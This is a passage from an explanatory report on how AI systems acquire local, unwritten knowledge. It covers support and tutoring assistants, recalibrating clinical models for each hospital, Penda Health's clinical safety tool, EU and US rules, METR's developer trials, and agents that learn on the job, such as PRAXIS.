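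An assistant can improve how a conversation feels without helping to solve more problems. A company that had recorded only ratings would have thought its new staff were solving more of them. An industrial site would make a similar mistake if it trained a model on the shifts with the fewest recorded alarms, because some crews might be turning alarms off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, which individual staff seldom see but which occur often enough in the pooled chats for the system to learn from. Pooling can therefore help with safety, up to a point. On the rarest topics the system had too little data and sensibly offered no suggestion, but a site's most dangerous situations are likely to be among those topics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that top staff followed the suggestions more over time, which could leave later models with fewer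 original solutions to learn from.

### Asking a model to explain the experts

The support model's knowledge stayed in its weights, where nobody could read it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write down what expert tutors do. They gave it 320 short conversations between a maths tutor and a child who had just made a mistake, each with a reply by a novice tutor and one by an expert, and it produced a list of eight steps. The list could be compared with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors.

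In the next part of the study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths wrote replies to children's mistakes. Some got the model's steps, some got the experts' framework, and others got different guidance or none. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Without guidance, novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the experts' framework the gap was 0.43, and with the model's steps it disappeared. Replies written with the model's steps scored about 0.52 points higher than those written with the experts' framework. With guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations, the gap was 0.48, so seeing the conversations made the guidance better.

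The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. Replies written with the model's steps scored higher on caring than those written with the experts' framework, but there was no significant difference in usefulness. One of the model's steps was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is easy to follow. The experts' framework included encouragement only as one of many options, so its format may have held the novices back more than anything the experts couldn't put into words. In another test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and it scored about as well overall with general teaching tips from public web pages as with the steps from the conversations. The steps did make its replies more useful, so the conversations had added something specific to maths tutoring. But it isn't clear that much of it was tacit, and none of it was local to one school.

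### Interviewing the staff

A model could also ask employees what they know. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that interviews employees to work out what a company's data table means. After each answer, the agent updates its description of the table, checks it for gaps, and decides whether to ask another question or move on to a colleague someone has mentioned. They tested it in 864 simulated companies of 20 to 200 employees, with GPT-4o mini playing every employee. In each company, one employee started with complete knowledge of the table, and pieces of that knowledge spread from person to person, much like a disease.

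In 94.9% of the simulations, the agent's final description mentioned every column of the table. This was easy to achieve because the agent had the column names from the start. Another model scored the descriptions 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.7 for coherence. The agent often did well without meeting the one employee who knew everything, because it could piece the facts together from people who each knew a few.

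The researchers had already put the knowledge into words when they wrote the simulated employees' instructions. In Collins's terms, the agent was collecting relational knowledge. Real employees might forget, disagree, or keep quiet to protect their jobs. The agent also had a list of columns to ask about, whereas nobody at the chemical works knows to ask about the valve.

The support and tutoring studies depended on records of what people did and some sign of who did it well. That sign was a solved problem in the support chats and a label on the expert's reply in the tutoring data. Interviews need neither the records nor the sign, but they do need someone who knows the answer and can say it. The works' control logs don't show which order is better, because every shutdown ended safely. An agent that writes software can try a change and see within minutes whether the tests fail, but nobody can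 try the other order on the valve. The works would therefore do better to have an agent ask each operator what they would never do during a shutdown, and why.

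## Fitting clinical AI to each hospital, 2021 to 2026

Unlike the chemical works, hospitals have records of thousands of past cases and their outcomes. A hospital can use these records to measure how badly a model fits its patients, and often to correct the model, without anyone having to explain what makes the hospital different. How well this works depends on what differs between the hospitals where the model was trained and the one using it.

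### Three ways in which hospitals differ

Let *x* be what a model receives about a patient, such as age, test results and notes, and let *y* be the true outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. Statisticians call a known outcome a *label*. The pattern in any hospital's data can be broken down in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

A move to a new hospital can change any of these terms, and the remedy depends on which.

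| What differs | Term that changes | Term that stays the same | Can the hospital correct it without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the patients are (*covariate shift*) | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | Mostly, if the old data include enough patients of each kind |
| How common the disease is (*label shift*) | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | Yes, if it knows or can estimate the new rate |
| What the same data mean (*concept shift*) | P(*y* given *x*) | Possibly none | No |

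If only the mix of patients changes, a model that estimated risk correctly for every kind of patient would remain correct. Real models are less accurate for kinds of patients who were rare in their training data. Engineers can retrain such a model on the old cases, weighting each by P_new(*x*) / P_old(*x*), which is how common that kind of patient is in the new population relative to the old one. If people over 80 made up 10% of the old patients and make up 30% of the new ones, each old case over 80 counts three times. This method requires data on the new patients' characteristics but not their outcomes. It can't correct for kinds of patients who never appeared in the old data.

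A model that works equally well at two hospitals can still give a much larger share of false alarms at the one where the disease is rarer. Suppose it flags 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). If 10% of patients at the first hospital are ill, then out of every 1,000 patients it flags 80 of the 100 ill ones and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 47% of its alarms are true. If 2% are ill at the second, it flags 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 14% of its alarms are true and nurses would soon have good reason to ignore them.

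The predicted risks need adjusting too, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital ÷ odds of disease at the old one)

A predicted risk of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The odds of disease fall from 0.10/0.90 to 0.02/0.98, a ratio of 0.18. Multiplying the predicted odds by this ratio gives new odds of about 0.079, or a corrected risk of about 7%.

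The second hospital may not know that its rate is 2%, but it can estimate this from how often the alarm goes off. With the sensitivity and specificity above:

rate of disease = (share of patients flagged − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10)

The model flags 11.4% of patients there, and (0.114 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 is 2%. Nobody has had to diagnose a single new patient.

This calculation assumes that ill patients look the same in the data at both hospitals. Suppose instead that 10% of patients at the new hospital are ill, as before, but its nurses record symptoms more sparingly. The model now flags 60% of the ill patients and 6% of the healthy ones. That is again 11.4% of all patients, so the formula still gives an illness rate of 2%, and the hospital would cut every 30% risk estimate to 7%. But 53% of the alarms are true, more than at the old hospital. The hospital can't distinguish the two cases from unlabelled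 data alone. Somebody has to check some patients' outcomes or know how the nurses write their notes.

In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) show that a model can be usefully corrected for a new hospital without labels. Doctors use a genetic test costing about $4,000 to help decide which breast cancer patients need chemotherapy. The researchers trained a model to estimate the test's score from an ordinary microscope slide and a few clinical facts. For each new hospital, they took 100 local patients, none of whom needed the genetic test, estimated the average score there from clinical facts alone, and rescaled the model's output to match.

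At four hospitals in Israel and Chicago that had test results to compare, at least 98.5% of the patients the model classified as low-risk did not score high on the test. Performance was also more consistent between hospitals after the rescaling. But the test is common in these places. In most of Africa, where doctors rarely use it and a substitute would be most valuable, nobody could check whether the clinical facts still predicted the same average score.

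### When the ranking holds but the risks are wrong

A model is well calibrated at a hospital if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease, and likewise for other risks. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can't reveal poor calibration. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues' *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) gives the example of a heart attack model whose risks are all 20 times too low. Its AUROC would be unaffected, but a doctor using it would tell a patient with a 40% risk that it was 2%, and the patient might go without preventive treatment.

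To measure calibration, statisticians compare predictions with outcomes by fitting a line:

log odds of the outcome = α + β × log odds of the predicted risk

The intercept α should be 0 and the slope β should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.3, a predicted 90% corresponds to an actual probability of 66%, and a predicted 10% to 34%.

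In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will fail to respond to radioactive iodine treatment. They trained it on patients at a hospital in Nanjing, then tested it on other patients from that hospital and, after that, on patients at a second Chinese hospital.

| | Same hospital | Second hospital |
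|---|---|---|
| Patients (number with the outcome) | 90 (14) | 122 (18) |
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Actual rate | 15.6% | 14.8% |
| Flagged patients who had the outcome | 82% | 40% |

The AUROC was almost the same at both hospitals. The calibration slope was already poor in Nanjing and only slightly worse at the second hospital. The model predicted half as many cases as occurred in Nanjing, but far too many at the second hospital. A doctor there who used the original cut-off would have found that most flagged patients never had the outcome. All of these figures are imprecise because there were so few cases.

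The odds correction would not help, since the outcome was about equally common at both hospitals. But a genetic mutation that the model treats as a warning sign was present in 24% of patients at the second hospital, compared with 2% of the Nanjing test group. Only 16 of the training patients had the mutation, so the model may have learned to give it too much weight. Some of the predicted failures also may not have happened yet, because half of the patients at the second hospital had been followed for 16 months or less, while the typical patient in Nanjing had been followed for nearly three years.

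Tan and colleagues conclude that a hospital has to recalibrate the model before relying on the risks it predicts. Hospitals usually do this by estimating α and β from local cases and using them to adjust each prediction, which doesn't change how patients are ranked. But if shorter follow-up caused part of the error, recalibrating at the second hospital would make the model understate patients' long-term risk.

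### Test everywhere, or find out why

Researchers disagree about how much of this work each hospital should do. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Alexey Youssef and colleagues (2023) argued that a good result at one outside hospital is weak evidence about the next. They wanted every hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to keep testing it afterwards. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports growing calls for such testing in heart imaging, and *From bedside to bench* says a tool can never be considered "fully validated" because patients and care keep changing.

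When a model performs badly, hospitals tend to adjust it to fit local data without asking why it was off. Swaminathan and colleagues call this reflexive recalibration and object to it. In their example, Hospital A builds a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently, and recalibrates it. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original at almost every other hospital. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the recalibrated model will soon be worse at Hospital B too.

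They also doubt that anybody knows what "local" means, because patients in London may differ more from patients in north-east England than from patients in Paris. Testing at every site may also be impractical. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds, and 5,000 separate studies of one sepsis model would cost too much.

They instead want an explanation that other hospitals can use without collecting more data. In one of their cases, developers built a model to predict prostate cancer from a research study that asked every man about cancer in his family, including mild cases in distant relatives. In ordinary clinics, doctors tend to write down only the striking cases, such as a brother who died young. A recorded family history is therefore a stronger sign of risk in clinic records than in the study. This is a concept shift, which a model's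 error rate alone would not identify. Once someone has noticed the difference, any hospital can find out how its own doctors take a family history and choose a model accordingly.

In this case an investigation turned an unwritten local habit into explicit knowledge that a developer could use everywhere. That is encouraging for central training, but such discoveries depend on someone knowing both places well enough to spot the cause. Many of the explanations that Swaminathan and colleagues collected are only plausible, worded as "may be explained by", and the researchers accept that hospitals often lack the data or expertise to do better.

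The two positions overlap. The Stanford researcher Nigam Shah co-wrote both papers, and Swaminathan and colleagues don't oppose recalibration once somebody understands the cause. Hospitals still need regular testing to discover problems that need explaining. The positions differ on what to do next, and the case for finding the cause first seems stronger, at least where a hospital can stop using the predicted risks while it investigates.

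### Hospitals with too few patients

A small hospital may be unable to recalibrate well. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a network in Tennessee with one large city hospital and two smaller ones in mainly rural areas. All three used the same index to predict whether a patient would be readmitted or die within 30 days. The researchers compared each hospital's number of cases with the number that statistical guidelines call for.

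| Hospital | Cases needed | Cases available |
|---|---|---|
| City | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| Smaller, first | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller, second | 15,299 | 905 |

Combining the three hospitals' cases supplied enough data but didn't solve the problem. The city hospital contributed 88% to 97% of the cases, so the combined correction was almost the same as that hospital's own. When the small hospitals used only their own cases, calibration improved on average but became more erratic. Duplicating cases to get enough data worked at the first small hospital but failed at the second, probably because the same few patients appeared repeatedly.

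Brown and colleagues then tested artificial patients, using records from intensive care units across the United States. They trained software on a small hospital's cases to generate similar ones, and methods based on neural networks improved calibration most. The artificial cases may make the estimates more stable, but they can't add information about a kind of patient the hospital has never treated.

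Large language models also have this problem. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, tested a model that predicts readmission at four hospitals in one New York system. They first fine-tuned it on notes from all four hospitals together, then separately on each hospital's own notes, and tested both versions on later patients.

| Hospital | Notes for local training | AUROC, trained on all four | AUROC, trained locally |
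|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

The smallest hospital gained most from local training, but its model was still not much better than guessing. The pooled model had been useless there, although the hospital belonged to the same organisation as the others. Local training also improved calibration there, but calibration remained poor. Adding similar notes from the larger hospitals worsened the results for new patients at both small hospitals.

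Local adaptation may not make central models safe everywhere, because the hospitals that differ most from the training data are often small. Small hospitals have the fewest cases to adapt a model with and probably the fewest staff to do it.

### Training on many hospitals or on one

Few published studies test whether a clinical model works outside the hospital where it was developed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on breathing problems around surgery, only nine of which had tested a model at another institution. The reviewers expect hospitals to adapt or build their own models before anyone can safely use one model widely.

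Researchers have run more of these tests for sepsis than for most conditions. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) cites a model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 where it was developed to 0.76 at another hospital. After its sepsis model failed in Michigan, Epic responded with a version that each hospital trains on data from its own patients. This should correct for differences in who the patients are, how common sepsis is and how staff record it.

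Local training can also raise a model's measured accuracy without helping it warn staff any sooner. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that Epic's original model did little better than guessing in Michigan once it left out predictions made after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from detecting that doctors were already worried. A model trained at one hospital could learn how that hospital's doctors act when they are worried, and so appear more accurate. A hospital that retrains such a model therefore has to test it on the hours before staff became suspicious.

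Fine-tuning one hospital's model on a smaller amount of data from another, a form of *transfer learning*, is a compromise between central and local training. In 2021 Gabriel Wardi and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts septic shock, using records of more than 180,000 emergency patients at two American medical centres. Further training on the second centre's data significantly improved the model's performance there, to about the same level as at the first. Only 723 patients in the study developed septic shock more than four hours after arrival, so neither centre alone had many examples to train on.

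Hospitals can share a much more general starting point too. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) adapted a model trained on the coded records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to a children's hospital in Toronto and a hospital in Boston. After further training on local records, the model needed less than 1% of the labelled examples to match an ordinary model trained on all of them. It also needed 60% to 90% less data than a general model that a hospital trained from scratch. Most of what the model had to learn about medical records was evidently the same in all three places.

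New York University's hospitals went further towards local training. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a language model trained on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 of the hospitals' own patients. It first learned to fill in missing words, then was fine-tuned on five prediction tasks, including deaths, readmissions and refused insurance claims. On readmission, its AUROC was about 0.80, roughly 0.05 higher than that of a traditional model built on a few selected measurements. In a comparison on 20 patients, NYUTron caught 82% of the readmissions, while the typical doctor caught 50% with the same rate of false alarms.

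But most of the benefit didn't come from pretraining on these particular hospitals' notes. The researchers compared NYUTron with a model pretrained on medical notes from Florida. NYUTron predicted readmissions in New York better with 1,000 local examples for fine-tuning, but the advantage disappeared with many more. Local data did matter for fine-tuning. For both a Manhattan hospital and a Brooklyn one in the same system, fine-tuning on the hospital's own cases gave better results than fine-tuning on the other's. NYUTron's AUROC also fell from 0.84 on patients from the years it had learned from to 0.80 on later patients, which supports Youssef's case for repeated testing.

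Its successor, Lang1, learned from a mixture of the hospitals' records and a much larger amount of internet text (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*). Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of five tasks, with AUROCs from 0.366 to 0.717. After fine-tuning, a version of Lang1 with a billion weights outperformed fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size. It also transferred well to another health system, which means much of what it had learned was about hospitals in general.

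Without fine-tuning, models did well only at predicting death. This is probably because the signs of dying are much the same everywhere and medical texts describe them, whereas an insurer's refusal of a claim depends on local contracts and on how clerks fill in forms. If so, a general model needs local training mainly where the outcome depends on what people at the site decide.

In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) of the company Lightning Rod Labs used intensive care notes to create questions such as whether a patient would need a ventilator later in the same stay. They trained a small adapter for an open model on 6,400 of these questions, which raised the model's AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799 and greatly improved its calibration. GPT-5 scored 0.795 with no extra training and was almost as well calibrated. The difference in AUROC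 is too small to matter on a test of 500 questions, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. For questions about the course of an illness, a hospital may now get as much from a better general model as from training a weaker one on its own notes.

### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, fitted a general model to its clinics without training it. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship and treat nearly every kind of complaint. Penda had first tried fixed rules, building decision trees into its record software from 2019. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, helped by other improvements made at the time. But the rules covered only some common conditions.

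Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used an early language-model assistant, which gave advice when they clicked a button, in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt it to run in the background on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finishes part of the record, the model checks it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem, and the clinician must read the warning before continuing but may overrule it.

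All the local knowledge went into the instructions and the software around the model. The prompt described Penda's circumstances, summarised the relevant guidelines, and gave examples of what deserved each colour. Missing vital signs were to trigger red. At first, an incomplete medical history also triggered red. This was medically reasonable but required more writing than the clinics could manage, so Penda relaxed the standard. Clinicians' feedback also helped Penda stop the model from asking for tests that the clinics didn't have. Because none of this changed the model's weights, Penda could replace GPT-4o with a better or cheaper model and keep the instructions and software.

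Penda learned some of what it needed to know only when people used the tool. The developers had planned to check each record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the treatment to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take the advice back, so Penda moved the check earlier. Staff who watched clinicians in every clinic found that replies were arriving too slowly, a problem earlier tests had missed. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so warnings came too late. GPT-4o could not have learned about these habits from medical texts, and neither could a larger model.

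With the tool alone, clinicians who could see its warnings left only slightly fewer of the serious problems uncorrected during the first month than colleagues for whom it ran silently.

Penda's reviewers thought the warnings were mostly sound, so they worked on how staff used them. Respected clinicians at each clinic coached the others and discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care. Managers told each clinician how often they left a red warning unresolved and how that rate compared with their peers' rates, and many clinicians were surprised by the results. The share of unresolved warnings then fell substantially.

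The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also learned from it, since the share of their visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%.

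Patients' reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The raters judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda and the health organisation PATH have since begun a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes.

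### What the law asks about local data

Article 10(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where its developer intends people to use it. Most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment are high-risk under the Act. However, the duty applies only as far as the system's intended purpose requires, so a developer that sells to hospitals across Europe does not have to collect data from each one.

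The Act originally applied this article to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed that to 2 August 2028. They set 2 December 2027 as the date for the separate uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where these requirements would not apply to them directly.

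Article 26 will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems in use and, where they control the input data, to make sure it suits the system's purpose. This falls short of the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues proposed, because hospitals will not have to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients before they start using it.

American rules don't require such a test either. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for the whole country. Since 2024 its guidance has described how a developer can get advance approval for planned changes to an AI device, including changes that differ between hospitals. This gives developers a legal way to recalibrate a model for each site, provided they specify beforehand what they will change and how they will test it.

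A separate federal rule covers certified patient-record software, such as Epic's. Since January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with this software have had to show users how they tested the tools, with an entry for how well each one works on local data. They may state that this information isn't available. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the disclosure requirement, saying it burdened developers.

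## AI agents that learn on the job, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent might learn a workplace's unwritten rules the way a new employee learns most of them, by working there. Researchers have tested this mainly in software, which is among the easiest settings to learn in because an agent can try a change, see the result within seconds and usually undo it.

### Developers who knew their code better than the AI did

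*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers from large open-source projects. The developers had a great deal of local knowledge, having worked for an average of five years on projects that averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, that took about two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

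The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, though the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. After the trial they still believed AI had made them 20% faster, so a site's staff may also be poor judges of whether an AI tool is helping them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked undocumented knowledge of the code. The evidence for the last came from the developers' comments. One said the AI acted like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Another said the model didn't know what data the code would receive, so it couldn't tell that one line had to stay for "this weird case of backwards compatibility".

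These comments show that the AI lacked local knowledge, but not how much time developers lost as a result. The trial was too small to separate the five explanations. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, as we'd expect if the AI lacked something they knew. But they may also have worked so fast on familiar tasks that the AI could save them little time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) estimated that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

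METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task, making a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. Newer models evidently help people more, but a task that METR chose can't show whether the models have caught up with developers on code those developers have maintained for years.

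### Long tasks that need no local knowledge

Agents have improved very quickly at work that an outsider could do. METR measures this by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update found that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

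METR makes most of its time-horizon tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and somebody who knew the project might need less. A long time horizon therefore shows that a model is a capable newcomer, but not how quickly it would learn a particular project.

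Models also do worse when their answers cannot be checked automatically. Faisal describes a test in which models designed evaluations for METR's own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5's came close. A good design depends partly on local knowledge of what METR already has and needs, and partly on general research judgement.

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do tasks assigned by its own researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time.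 The length extrapolated from METR's tests was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Missing local knowledge could explain some of this gap, but so could vague instructions and differences in how the organisations estimate human working time. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which shows that agents are improving inside a real workplace as well as on METR's tasks.

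### An agent that practised on working code

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of unwritten knowledge. They used a benchmark drawn from 25 real software projects, in which an agent writes a missing piece of code and automatic tests check it. An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 passed every test on 19% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it all the existing code that the correct answer relied on, so that it didn't have to search for it, it still passed only about 23%. When they also let it explore the project and summarise what it had learned about that code, its success rate rose by only 4.8% in relative terms.

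The agent failed one task because it broke two of the project's unwritten rules. It had to set up a retrieval system, which compares a question's embedding with those of stored passages. Elsewhere in the project, the software put each question into a fixed template before computing its embedding. One rule was that the passages had to go into the same template, or the two sets of embeddings wouldn't match up properly. The agent instead computed embeddings from the bare passages, as the embedding function's specification allowed. Its code ran without an error but failed every test.

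The agent never looked for either rule, and its written reasoning contained no sign of doubt. There was no crash or error message that might have prompted it to investigate. Jiang and colleagues concluded that an agent can't search for knowledge it doesn't know it lacks. They built a system, also called PRAXIS, that gives the agent relevant notes without being asked.

To produce the notes, PRAXIS removes the code inside a working function (a named piece of a program) and has the agent rewrite it from a description. Software runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and reports any differences in their results. The agent gets up to three rounds to correct its version. If the new version still fails, the agent can see the original. The agent then turns its mistakes into notes, each with a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score. PRAXIS attaches each note to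 the function it came from and to related functions, and shows it when the agent reads or edits any of them. The practice functions were separate from those in the test.

| Agent software | Model | Success without PRAXIS | Success with PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19% | 32% |
| SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 35% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 16% | 43% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3.6-Plus | 26% | 27% |

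GPT-5.5 gained the most, and Qwen3.6-Plus hardly gained at all. Practice accounts for only part of the improvement in the table. When PRAXIS extracted its notes directly from the code, without practice, DeepSeek's success rate still reached 27%, so practice added about 5 of the 13 percentage points. Most of the rest seems to have come from organising the notes well and showing them at the right moment, which may be why a plain summary of the code had helped so little.

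PRAXIS recovered some of this knowledge without asking a developer, so the working code must have contained it in some form, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as existing only in developers' minds. A developer could have stated the template rule in a sentence, which makes it what Collins calls relational knowledge. PRAXIS is good evidence that an agent can work out unwritten rules from a system that already follows them.

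The reasons for those rules are harder to recover. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) reviews several recent attempts to have AI work out a program's design from its code. They mostly succeeded in finding the parts and the connections between them, but not the ideas behind that structure. Sometimes the knowledge isn't in the code at all. Shaw describes an engineer whose software measured silicon wafers in a chip factory. He changed some data that it collected for internal use, and other teams complained. They had come to depend on that data, a fact that practising on his code would not have revealed.

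PRAXIS also needs a working original to compare with, and it treats whatever the original does as correct. An agent that practised on code with an old bug would learn to reproduce the bug. Outside software, there is often no original that an agent can safely experiment on. At the invented chemical works, the agent can't test closing the outlet valve first, because that could burst a pipe.

### Notes, instruction files and changing weights

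PRAXIS stores what the agent has learned as text and doesn't change the model's weights. Many agents now have this kind of *memory*, which they write during one task and read during the next. People can inspect and correct it, but a bad memory can make an agent perform worse than it would with none. Jiang and colleagues also tested SWE-Exp, which saves general lessons from earlier tasks. Its success rate was 8%, compared with 19% for an agent with no memory. They thought its lessons were too vague and that it had no way to filter out bad ones. Trace2Skill, which turns past work into reusable skills, reached 25%.

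PRAXIS does filter its notes, showing only those with a confidence of at least 0.7. If two notes express the same rule, it merges them:

merged confidence = 1 − (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂)

Merging two notes that each have a confidence of 0.6 produces one with a confidence of 0.84, so the agent now receives a rule that neither note could establish alone. The formula treats the notes as independent evidence, but the same model wrote both and may have made the same mistake twice.

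PRAXIS can also update its notes while the agent does real work. If a note contributes to a successful task, its confidence *c* becomes 1 − 0.8 × (1 − *c*). If the agent receives the note but the task fails, *c* becomes 0.8 × *c*. A warning that starts at 0.8 therefore falls to 0.64 after one failure, and the agent stops seeing it even if the failure had nothing to do with the warning. This would be a bad way to manage warnings about rare and serious dangers, though it may be sensible for weeding out poor coding advice.

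Staff can also write the notes themselves. Many software teams keep an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of every task. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) of ETH Zurich found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that these files, especially model-generated ones, tended to lower success rates and raised running costs by more than 20%. Agents followed the instructions, but many were unnecessary and made the task harder. The researchers recommended including only minimal requirements. An instruction such as "Never close this outlet valve first" belongs in such a file because an agent could not learn it from the drawings.

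Other methods change the weights while the model is in use. In 2025 Cursor began updating its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28% more often. Because all users share this model, it mainly learns habits common among programmers. A rule that holds at only one company would have little influence on it.

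A model could instead train on one site's information as it arrives. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues taught a model to write its own training examples from a new text and then train on them. Afterwards, it answered 47% of questions about the text correctly without seeing it, compared with about 33% before training on it. But as the model trained on one text after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

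This problem is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one. A network stores many things in the same weights, so a change that helps it learn new material can damage what it learned before. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by putting each site's training into a separate adapter. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forgot less when they learned by trial and error than when they trained on supplied answers, because their behaviour stayed closer to the original.

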